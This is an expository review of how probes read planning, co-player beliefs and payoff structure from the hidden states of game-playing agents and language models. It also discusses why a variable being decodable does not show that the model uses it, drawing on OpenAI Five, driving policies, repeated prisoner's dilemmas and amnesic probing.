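In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in a game that lasts about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019, used one recurrent network per character and trained by playing against current and past versions of itself. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear networks on OpenAI Five's hidden states to predict events such as the destruction of a tower.

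Labels were difficult to obtain because training used slices of 34 seconds, while the events of interest could be minutes away. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the event happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The label is

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t),$$

which is computed backwards from the end of the slice. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an event at step 4, the labels for steps 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The label rises as the event approaches and, because of the maximum, depends only on the next event. (For rewards, which add up, they used a sum instead.) At the end of a slice, where the future is unknown, the decoder's own current prediction takes the place of $y_{t+1}$. The decoder thus learns about distant events through a chain of its own predictions, much as reinforcement learning agents learn to estimate future reward.

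The actual value was $\gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}$, with about 7.5 steps per second. An event 30 seconds away has a label of about 0.78, and one 60 seconds away about 0.61. The decoder learns the average label for the situation, so its output combines how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. An output of 0.61 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 60 seconds, or that it has a 78 percent chance of falling in 30 seconds and otherwise will never fall.

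Raiman and colleagues compared predictions of the team's own objectives, such as the current player destroying a tower, with predictions of the enemy's objectives, which are to destroy the team's buildings. Predictions of the team's objectives were best at about version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Based on when correct predictions first appeared, they conclude that the agents planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

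A network's hidden state may predict its own character's actions because it helps cause them. The network doesn't control the enemy, so a prediction of the enemy's actions must be a forecast. The later improvement for enemy objectives fits this interpretation, because an agent has access to its own plans as soon as it has any but must infer the enemy's from partial sightings. However, the enemy in these games was a version of the same system, so an agent could forecast the enemy's moves from its own habits, as it could with any co-player that is a copy.

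A probe can also use the agent's own plan to forecast what the enemy will do. If the whole team is about to attack the far side of the map, its towers are in danger. A probe that detects the planned attack could predict the loss of those towers without any information about the enemy's intentions. The researcher could check this by giving the baseline probe the agent's upcoming actions and measuring how much the hidden state improves the prediction.

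The evidence for planning is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Raiman and colleagues don't report a decoder trained on the observations for comparison, and a nonlinear decoder could learn that a damaged tower with five attackers nearby will soon fall. Dating a prediction from its earliest correct appearance can also overstate the lead time, since a decoder that constantly raised false alarms would have very long lead times.

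An episode from the match against the champions is more persuasive. The decoder predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then dropped the prediction when an enemy character came to defend it. But the label records whether the tower was destroyed, which depends on both sides, so the agent may have changed its plan or kept the same plan with less chance of success.

### Other cars, a few seconds ahead

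Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed simulated driving policies for where surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later. One policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and others were trained to imitate recorded human driving. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and the probe predicted which square another vehicle would occupy. They subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input, because a car's present position already reveals much about where it will be a second later.

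Probes on the learned representations did better than probes on the raw input, though for the imitation policies the gains came mostly in easy cases such as driving straight. The reinforcement learning policy's advantage shrank as its training data grew to 10,000 scenes, even though its driving improved. Jeon and colleagues found that this policy's activations increasingly emphasised its own future path. Better driving evidently doesn't require other agents' futures to become steadily easier to decode from the policy's activations.

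With more data, the advantage over the raw input grew for vehicles that would be close to the car and shrank for distant ones. But among nearby vehicles, the policies still didn't clearly favour those that were approaching over those that were moving away. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the dangerous area rose sharply only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. This was clearest for an imitation policy, since there were few crashes to analyse for the reinforcement learning policy.

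Crashes are a biased sample, though. A policy that detects danger early will usually avoid it, so those episodes don't appear in an analysis of collisions. The late signal may explain why these crashes happened, but we would need to compare them with near misses before concluding that the policies generally detect danger too late.

Jeon and colleagues also changed the representation of another vehicle's future position and checked whether the car's own plan changed. It did in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement learning policy. They read the plan with a second probe instead of letting the car drive on, so these results concern the link between two decoded quantities. The car's actual steering might have changed less or not at all.

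### Which past actions are worth remembering?

A co-player's future actions are uncertain, but the agent has often observed the past ones directly. It is only worth testing whether the hidden state retains those past actions once we know what information the best policy needs to retain.

The focal agent sometimes needs very little information to predict its partner's next move. Against a known tit-for-tat player, the agent's own last move is enough. Against grim trigger, the agent needs to know whether it has ever defected, a single bit that it may have to remember for the whole game.

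Co-players with unknown habits require more. Suppose that a co-player's probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round, as with the fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma. There are four possible outcomes, and so four unknown probabilities. If each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the co-player has cooperated $c$ times and defected $d$ times after a given outcome, the probability that it will cooperate the next time is

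$$\frac{c+1}{c+d+2}.$$

Eight cooperations in ten cases give an estimated probability of cooperation of 9/12, or 0.75. The best policy therefore needs eight counts, the latest outcome and the number of rounds left. It doesn't need a separate record of the co-player's move in round 7, because the counts already include it. Failure to decode that move with a probe is therefore not evidence of a defect in the agent.

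One control specific to past actions is to compare how well the probe recovers two equally old facts, only one of which matters. For example, each round could show the agent a random symbol that has no effect on anything. If the probe recovers the symbol from ten rounds ago as well as it recovers an equally old defection that still matters, the network may just be retaining its inputs, as an untrained network does for a while. If the probe recovers only the defection, training has probably shaped what the network retains.

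### A stored move, or a belief about its cause?

A probe for a past action can also succeed when the agent's hidden state no longer encodes the action itself, only an estimate of the co-player's type that was based on it. Suppose a friendly type of co-player cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round, a hostile type cooperates with probability 0.1, and the two types are equally common. After five rounds, a probe is used to decode the co-player's move in round 2. If the hidden state encodes only a good estimate of the type, the probe can output "cooperated" for friendly co-players and "defected" for hostile ones, and it will be right about 90 percent of the time.

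To tell whether a probe reads a stored move or relies on the co-player's type, the researcher can restrict the test to episodes in which a friendly co-player defected in round 2 or a hostile one cooperated. A probe that relies on the type will almost always be wrong on these episodes, while one that reads a stored move will still be right.

A second test varies the order of events. Each cooperation multiplies the odds that the co-player is friendly by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. Four cooperations and one defection therefore leave the odds at $9^3$, or 729 to 1, whichever round the defection came in. The researcher can feed such histories to the frozen network, vary the focal agent's own moves, and train a probe to predict which round contained the defection. The researcher should hold out some sequences of the agent's own moves for testing, because the probe could otherwise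 memorise the small number of histories. If the probe beats chance on the held-out sequences, the hidden state contains information beyond a belief about the co-player's type.

When co-players react to the focal agent, the researcher can test directly whether the agent represents why a co-player defected. A defection right after the focal agent's own defection may be retaliation, while the same defection after a long run of mutual cooperation suggests an unreliable partner. A stored record of the move would be the same in both histories, but a belief about the reason for it should differ and should accompany different predictions of the co-player's next moves.

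### Hidden cards in Yōkai

The card game Yōkai requires both memory and inference. Players try to arrange face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. Each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and turns over or places a hint card. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025) trained agents on a small version with nine cards in three colours. Each agent can see which cards its partner looks at, but not their colours.

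An agent can therefore know a card's colour from having looked at it earlier or from something its partner did. Suppose the partner looks at two cards and moves one next to the other. If the agent remembers that the moved card is blue, the other card is probably blue too.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each card's colour from the agents' activations at every step. The probes did well in the early and middle parts of the game, then got worse. The researchers compared the results with those of an imaginary player that looks at a new card whenever it can and never forgets. They conclude that the agents fail to keep track of the colours over longer games, which would mean that the problem is not only in how the agents use the information.

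The decline points to forgetting. The gap to the imaginary player is harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps looking at the same cards has less to remember. It would help to score the probe separately for cards the agent has seen, cards only its partner has seen, and cards nobody has seen. The first score would measure memory, the second would measure inference from the partner's behaviour, and the third would show how much the probe can get from elimination or chance.

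Other experiments in the same study show that forgetting can't be the whole problem. When the observation included every card the agent had already seen, the best agent won 72 percent of games, while five people who played 25 games won 95 percent. Players score more if they end the game early, which requires confidence about cards they haven't seen. The people did this successfully in 65 percent of games, and the agents with perfect memory never did. Pairing agents from separate training runs cut their success rate by 88.5 percent on average, which means that much of the apparent understanding between partners consisted of conventions specific to their training run.

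Ruhdorfer and colleagues also set up a position in which the partner's last move revealed the colour of an unseen card, and a single move would complete the blue group. They used agents trained to rely less on such conventions. When they ranked all possible actions by probability, the winning move had an average rank of 86.5 for the agent with perfect memory, well behind moves that were simply wrong, which averaged 30.3. Probing this agent for the unseen card's colour in the same position would show whether it never made the inference, or made it and chose another move.

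## Decoding the payoff structure

How an agent should treat its co-player depends on the game's payoffs. For example, against a co-player that retaliates, cooperating is best under some payoffs and defecting is best under others. An agent could represent the payoffs in at least four senses, and each needs its own probe.

- **Its own expected return.** How much reward will the agent collect from here on? This single number is called the value of the situation.
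- **Its own payoff table.** What does it earn for each combination of actions? With two actions per player, the table has four numbers: $R$ if both cooperate, $P$ if both defect, $T$ if the agent defects against a cooperator, and $S$ if it cooperates against a defector.
- **The co-player's payoffs.** These are another four numbers, which may differ from the agent's own.
- **The class of game.** Is it a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt (where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, but costly alone) or pure coordination (where the players only need to match)?

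*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses four classes of two-player game, which two payoff comparisons can tell apart. Defecting pays more against a cooperator if $T>R$, and more against a defector if $P>S$. Both inequalities hold in the prisoner's dilemma and neither holds in the harmony game. Only $T>R$ holds in the snowdrift game, and only $P>S$ holds in the stag hunt. Only $P>S$ holds in pure coordination too, so a label that separates it from the stag hunt also has to record whether mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.

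### A value estimate is not a model of the game

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$ becomes a stag hunt if $T$ is lowered to 2. Two agents that always cooperate earn 3 per round in either game, and two that always defect earn 1. These values are identical across the games, even though defecting once against a cooperator gains 2 points in the dilemma and loses 1 in the stag hunt. Value can also vary while the payoffs stay fixed. An agent that always cooperates in the dilemma earns 3 per round against tit-for-tat and 0 against a defector, so a value probe may mostly detect the co-player's type.

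A separate value for each action doesn't solve the problem. If the co-player cooperates with probability $q$ in a single round, the two action values are

$$Q_C=qR+(1-q)S,\qquad Q_D=qT+(1-q)P.$$

An agent that stores these two numbers can choose the better action, but nobody can recover four payoffs and $q$ from them.

The actor-critic method that Weis and colleagues used for some of their agents trains a value estimate alongside the policy. If both use the same hidden state, it is not surprising that a probe can decode value from that state.

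Researchers have found value estimates in language models that have no dedicated component for producing them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B learn a two-step task by trial and error within its prompt. Only the second step gave a reward, so the first choice had value but no immediate reward. Some features of the model's activations correlated with immediate rewards and some with longer-run values. In a second task, the features matched values computed from the true rewards better than values computed from random ones. Payoff studies could use the same control. Switching off a feature that tracked the gap between expected and actual reward made the model worse at the two-step task.

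In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used a probe on less than 1 percent of a layer's activations to predict whether a model would solve a problem before it had written anything. They then used the probe to choose 1 percent of one layer's activations and set them to zero, which cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75 to 20 percent on average over four layers. Zeroing a random 1 percent made almost no difference. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the activations chosen with the probe may overlap with unusually large ones.

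Neither study involved a co-player. In the closest multi-agent equivalent, Raiman and colleagues predicted future rewards and the probability of winning from OpenAI Five's hidden states, but these predictions are also value estimates.

### Why raw payoffs make a poor label

Suppose every payoff $x$ in a game of $n$ rounds becomes $ax+b$, with $a>0$. Each policy's total reward is then multiplied by $a$ and increased by $nb$. The ranking of policies stays the same, so an agent can play the best policy without representing the scale or the offset. (This fails if the agent's actions can end the game early, because a positive $b$ then favors longer games.) Failure to decode the raw payoffs therefore doesn't show that the agent is defective. If a probe does recover them, it may be reading the value estimate, which changes with scale.

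In a game played only once, adding a constant to both of the agent's payoffs against a particular move by the co-player also doesn't affect the agent's choice. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) uses such changes to describe a two-action game with two numbers instead of eight, without altering its equilibria.

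Those two numbers are the wrong label for a repeated game. If we add 4 to the agent's two payoffs when the co-player defects, the payoffs change from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 5, 3, 5 and 4. In a single round, defecting still gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But mutual defection now gives the agent 5 and mutual cooperation gives it 3, so repetition no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

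*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) removes only the scale and offset of the payoffs in repeated dilemmas. This leaves the gain from defecting against a cooperator, $g=(T-R)/(R-P)$, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, $\ell=(P-S)/(R-P)$. In data from 15 papers on human players, the scale and offset had no statistically significant effect on cooperation.

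Trained networks may be less consistent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27 and 91 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 37 and 45 percent. The study took its version of the game from *FAIRGAME* (2025), which had found that language models cooperate less under harsher payoffs and more under milder ones, as theory predicts. That finding is weak evidence that the models worked out the incentives if scale alone can change behaviour this much. Reinforcement learning agents can also be sensitive to scale, because larger rewards produce larger weight updates unless the algorithm normalises them. It helps to check how the frozen agent behaves in rescaled games before choosing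 a label that assumes invariance.

### When cooperation pays

A better label is one that determines what the agent should do. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. Suppose the co-player plays grim trigger and so never forgives a defection. Cooperating forever is worth

$$R+\gamma R+\gamma^2R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

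If the agent defects, it gets $T$ once. After that it should keep defecting, because $P>S$, so defecting is worth $T+\gamma P/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because each round of mutual cooperation leaves the agent with the same choice as before. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\ge T+\frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $R\ge(1-\gamma)T+\gamma P$, which rearranges to

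$$\gamma\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

Rescaling the payoffs multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, and an offset cancels out.

| Payoffs ($T$, $R$, $P$, $S$) | Threshold | Best policy if $\gamma=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Cooperate |
| 11, 7, 3, 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 | Cooperate |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | Defect |
| 10, 3, 1, 0 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | Defect |

*Discounted Repeated Games*, from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course on game theory, works through the first and last rows. The second row doubles every payoff in the first and adds 1. The third changes a single payoff by 1 point and reverses the best policy.

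A probe could target either the threshold or which side of it the game is on. If $\gamma$ is the same in every episode, the best policy against grim trigger depends only on the side. If the chance of another round varies between episodes, an agent has a reason to represent the threshold more precisely.

The label must also match the co-players' strategies. Against tit-for-tat, the agent can defect once and then return to cooperation. This replaces $R+\gamma R$ with $T+\gamma S$ over two rounds, so cooperation also requires $\gamma\ge(T-R)/(R-S)$, or 2/3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the co-player is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect unconditionally, starting with cooperation is at least as good as starting with defection when $\gamma\ge(g+\ell)/(1+g+\ell)$, which is 0.6 for the same payoffs.

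People respond to the grim-trigger threshold, though not reliably. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that players in their seventh repeated game cooperated in the first round 49 percent of the time when the discount factor reached the threshold and 14 percent when it didn't.

### Training across payoff tables

If payoffs never change during training, the network can build them into its weights, and its activations don't need to vary with them. Some of Weis and colleagues' agents learned to predict rewards as well as actions, but always in the same prisoner's dilemma. Probing these agents for payoffs would have been impossible because the label had only one value.

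The environment should therefore draw a new payoff table for each episode without showing it to the agent. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) prevents memorisation by generating a new table at every training step, but it puts the table in the prompt. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) trains reinforcement learning agents on ten tables and tells them which one they are playing. In either setting, a payoff probe could succeed by decoding the input. If the agent observes only the two moves and its own reward, it has to infer the table.

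This creates a difficulty with grim trigger, because the agent can learn $T$ and $P$ only by defecting, which ends cooperation for good. One solution is to start each episode with four demonstration rounds, in which the environment chooses both players' moves and covers each combination once, in random order. The agent then plays a fresh co-player under the same payoffs.

Without demonstrations, the agent's policy limits what it can learn. An agent that always cooperates never observes $T$ or $P$. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), in which language-model agents infer hidden payoffs from noisy rewards, therefore aims to recover only the payoffs that matter for decisions the agents reach. An agent's own behaviour can also confine it to a few states, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probes its agents on random play as well.

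The sampled games should lie on both sides of the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, defecting against grim trigger is better than cooperating only when $R-P$ is less than 1 percent of $T-P$. Ending the game with probability 0.4 after each round lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.59 and removes the known last round, in which defecting is always best.

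The choice of label affects how well the baselines do. For a fixed $\gamma$, the side depends on whether a weighted sum of the payoffs, $R-(1-\gamma)T-\gamma P$, is positive. A linear probe can compute this sum from a hidden state that only stores the rewards, so the same probe trained directly on the four demonstration rewards should also do very well. The threshold is a ratio, which is harder for a linear probe to compute from stored rewards. If the agent trains on payoffs of many sizes, the researcher can fit a threshold probe on small payoffs and test it on payoffs ten times as large. A probe that used a weighted sum of stored rewards would give answers about ten times too big.

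To test for memorisation, the researcher can remove every table in which $T$ and $P$ are both high from the agent's training, keep those in which only one is high, and test both behaviour and probe on the missing combinations. To test whether the probe only picks up the agent's own plans, the researcher can have an unconditional defector play a few rounds between the demonstrations and grim trigger. The agent should defect against it whatever the threshold, so a probe that still finds the side of the threshold during those rounds isn't just decoding the agent's next move.

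### The co-player's payoffs

In a symmetric game, the co-player's payoff table can be derived from the agent's own. In a zero-sum game, the co-player's payoffs are the agent's with the sign reversed. Researchers testing whether an agent represents its co-player's payoffs therefore have to draw the two tables independently.

If the agent can't see the co-player's rewards, it has to infer them from behaviour, which is often impossible. A co-player that defects every round may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where it expects the agent to defect. It may also be following a fixed script regardless of its payoffs.

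Noisy behaviour reveals more but still leaves gaps. A common model, the quantal response, assumes that a player who expects to gain $\Delta$ from defecting does so with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how closely it follows its incentives. Doubling all the payoffs and halving $\beta$ leaves behaviour unchanged. *What game are we playing?* (2018) learns payoffs from observed actions by assuming this kind of play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates payoffs and $\beta$ together, and fixes the overall size of the reward parameters by convention. In the experiments of *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), estimated payoffs did not necessarily approach the true ones even when they reproduced the players' behaviour.

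To separate payoffs from behaviour, the researcher can compare episodes in which the moves and the focal agent's rewards are the same but the co-player's payoffs differ. If the agent can't see the co-player's rewards, its histories and hidden states are identical across these episodes, so a probe that succeeds must be relying on leaked information. If the agent can see those rewards, a successful probe shows that the agent's hidden state kept information about them beyond what the co-player's moves reveal.

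Training encourages an agent to keep that information only if it helps predict what the co-player will do later. The environment could include co-players that follow the demonstration and then switch to the best strategy for their own payoffs. The value-of-information calculation used for partner types can show how much reward the agent would gain from having that information.

### Evidence from matrix games

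Few published studies test directly for representations of the payoff structure, and none appears to have trained reinforcement learning agents on randomised, hidden payoffs and then probed them for the payoff table or the threshold. The closest work is on language models, which usually receive the table in their prompt.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four older open-weight models. Three cooperated in every round of a standard prisoner's dilemma when asked for an action without reasoning. They still cooperated at least 89 percent of the time in a neutrally framed version with every payoff doubled and increased by 1. This is consistent both with the invariance that theory predicts and with ignoring the payoffs. Renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" cut cooperation to between 36 and 52 percent,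 so the words had a large influence. A probe for the class of game could also succeed by detecting the words "cooperate" and "defect", which is a reason to randomise action names.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the failure to play the equilibrium to a circuit that these words trigger, "rather than missing competence". Their other results make the claim about competence doubtful. In 48 random games with neutral names, the best model played close to an equilibrium in 42 percent, and Llama-3-70B in none. Their probe identified the opponent's past moves perfectly, but this was easy because each prompt contained one of two uniform histories. They did not report a probe for the payoffs.

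*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a reasoning model's beliefs about its opponent in 250 games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the strategy only 26 percent of the time but gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is also best against an unconditional defector, so confusing the two doesn't change the best action. The model often calculated expected payoffs in its written reasoning, but the study's multiple-choice questions covered only the opponent's strategy and the model's next action. Another readout turned intermediate activations into words the model was poised to write, and found unspoken concepts such as fear of exploitation or punishment. These concepts are related to the payoffs, but finding them doesn't show that the payoff table can be decoded.

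*GIFT* (2026) is closer to the training needed for a payoff study. It trains language models on classic matrix games with reinforcement learning, and transforms the payoffs in ways that preserve each game's strategic structure. Probing such a model before and after training, on new payoffs with neutral action names, would show whether learning from reward makes the class of game easier to decode.

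## Why a successful probe does not show that the information is used

A probe can beat every baseline at recovering the partner's type from the focal agent's hidden state even if the agent treats all partners alike. The agent uses this information only if altering the encoded type would change its behaviour in the way expected for the new type. A probe can't test this because it reads the hidden state without altering it.

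### Two networks small enough to check by hand

In the first network, which we can call the idle-unit network, the hidden state has two units. Unit $h_1$ is +1 for a fast partner and −1 for a slow one. Unit $h_2$ is +1 if the agent's own task is to fetch onions and −1 if it is to serve soup. The agent heads for the onions with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4h_2}},$$

which is 0.98 or 0.02. A linear probe for the partner's type is right every time because it can read $h_1$. But $h_1$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent behaves the same way with both partners.

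In the other network, the product network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The partner's type is their product, $\theta=h_1h_2$. The policy has one more layer, which computes

$$\max(0,\,h_1+h_2)+\max(0,\,-h_1-h_2).$$

This is 2 when the units agree ($\theta=+1$) and 0 when they differ ($\theta=-1$). The agent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so its behaviour depends entirely on the partner's type.

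As in the game with the copier and the contrarian, neither unit alone is correlated with the type, so the best logistic probe gives each type a probability of one half. (Accuracy can be misleading in this case. A straight line can put three of the four combinations on the correct side, so it's safer to report the loss.)

Linear decodability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for use. A nonlinear probe would decode the type in the product network, and some probe must succeed whenever a variable affects the agent's action, because the network computes the action probabilities from the hidden state, and probabilities that differ between types help to predict the type. A better probe would not fix the problem with the idle-unit network, because it would still decode a type that the network does not use.

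A recurrent agent's hidden state may carry the partner's type forward to a step where it affects the action, even if it has no effect on the current action. For example, an agent that assigns jobs in a kitchen needs its partner's speeds only when it next reconsiders the assignment. To show that a recurrent agent does not use the information, researchers therefore have to check later actions as well as the current one.

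### Information that training leaves in place

Like the idle-unit network, which may look contrived, trained networks often contain information they don't need. Two 2020 studies of language networks popularized this point.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. They then probed the networks for tense, where guessing would score 50 percent. A recurrent network trained on this data scored 82.8 percent, and the same architecture trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences scored 82.9 percent.

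Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and close together.

In another of their experiments, networks were trained to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was pure noise. This partly answers the objection that training does not push a network to discard a variable that never changes, since the "c" did vary. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but retained less of the noise, so decodability may be somewhat better evidence of use in a small agent than in a large one.

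An agent that always trains with the same partner, like one in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen study, is in a similar position to the networks that saw only the past tense.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses information, by removing it. They studied six grammatical properties in the language model BERT. For each property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, compared with its accuracy of 94 percent before any removal.

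| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 7% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 13% | 90% | 12% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 32% | 92% | 62% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 94% |

Probes easily found the starts and ends of phrases in BERT's representations, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they altered.

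They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal (p = 0.871). This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The accuracies are also hard to compare because some properties are much easier to guess than others.

The large drops in the table also need correcting. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, deleting the same number of random directions harmed word prediction more than deleting the chosen ones. With a more precise removal method, word prediction fell to 65 percent for fine parts of speech, compared with 94 percent for random directions. BERT therefore does seem to use this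 property, but less than the original method suggested. The result for phrase boundaries is less vulnerable to this problem, because removing too much should have harmed word prediction, and no harm was found.

### Why some used variables are hard to see

How strongly a variable shows up in the activations is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones: an easy one, the value of one particular digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new strings. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that the easy fact accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden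 layer and the hard fact for only about 5 percent.

Easy features take up more of the representation than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To check that exactly one of two digits is 1, it can compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different traces in the activations, and an analysis that tests only for the final answer can miss them.

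A co-player's last move is easy for the network to compute. Whether the co-player reciprocates is harder, because the network has to compare the co-player's moves with the agent's own. A two-dimensional map of the agent's hidden states might therefore be organised entirely by the last move, even if the policy relies equally on both facts. Decoding the last move would also be weak evidence of learning. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe could decode the easy digit with at least 98 percent accuracy before the network was trained.

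In a single trained network, a probe can recover information from vectors that do not affect the answer, and recover it poorly from vectors that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision network that counts objects. The network represents each patch of the image as a vector and gives its answer from a separate summary vector. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the total count with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those patch vectors with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer.

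The final-layer patches resemble the idle unit, since the information is there but no longer reaches the output. The middle-layer patches are less like the product network. Replacing a whole vector changes everything in it, so the answer may have changed because of an intermediate quantity other than the count.

More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six models at eight stages of training. Linear probes recovered the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest stage, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the models' answers in 43 of the 48 cases. The models may still have used the variables, because the best direction for reading a variable may not be a good one for changing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe's direction into separate features, altered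 them in groups, and concluded that many of the features a probe relies on help predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

### Signalling without listening

Messages between agents can also carry information that the receiver does not use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for successful communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them.

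In one experiment, pairs of agents trained on games with two actions each and a new random payoff table every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages from a set of four, and then acted. The messages looked meaningful because their mutual information with the sender's next action was 0.20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), compared with 0.001 for random messages.

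To find out whether the receiver listened, Lowe and colleagues defined the causal influence of communication. In each test game $i$, the researcher gives the receiver every possible message $m$ in turn, keeps everything else fixed, and records the probability $p_i(a\mid m)$ of each action $a$. If the sender would send $m$ with probability $p_i(m)$, the joint probability is $p_i(a,m)=p_i(m)\,p_i(a\mid m)$. Over $T$ games, the measure is

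$$\text{CIC}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m}\sum_{a}p_i(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}.$$

Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the receiver cooperates with probability 0.9 after message A and 0.1 after message B. Its overall probability of cooperating is 0.5, and the influence in this game is

$$2\left(0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\right)\approx0.37,$$

out of a possible $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the receiver cooperated with the same probability after either message, the influence would be 0, even if the message perfectly revealed the sender's plan.

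We have to calculate influence separately for each game. Suppose that in a second game, with different payoffs, the same receiver cooperates with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The influence is again 0.37. But if we pool the two games, the receiver cooperates half the time after either message, and the messages seem to have no effect. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools games in this way, so it can fail to detect that a receiver's actions depend strongly on the messages.

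Lowe and colleagues' measure is zero in any game where the sender would always send the same message, even if the receiver would have reacted strongly to a different one. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this problem.

In the trained agents, the influence was close to its minimum. The published values have a floor of $\ln 4\approx1.386$ instead of 0, and the average was 1.408, which is 0.022 above the floor. In 89 percent of games, the value was within 2 percent of the floor.

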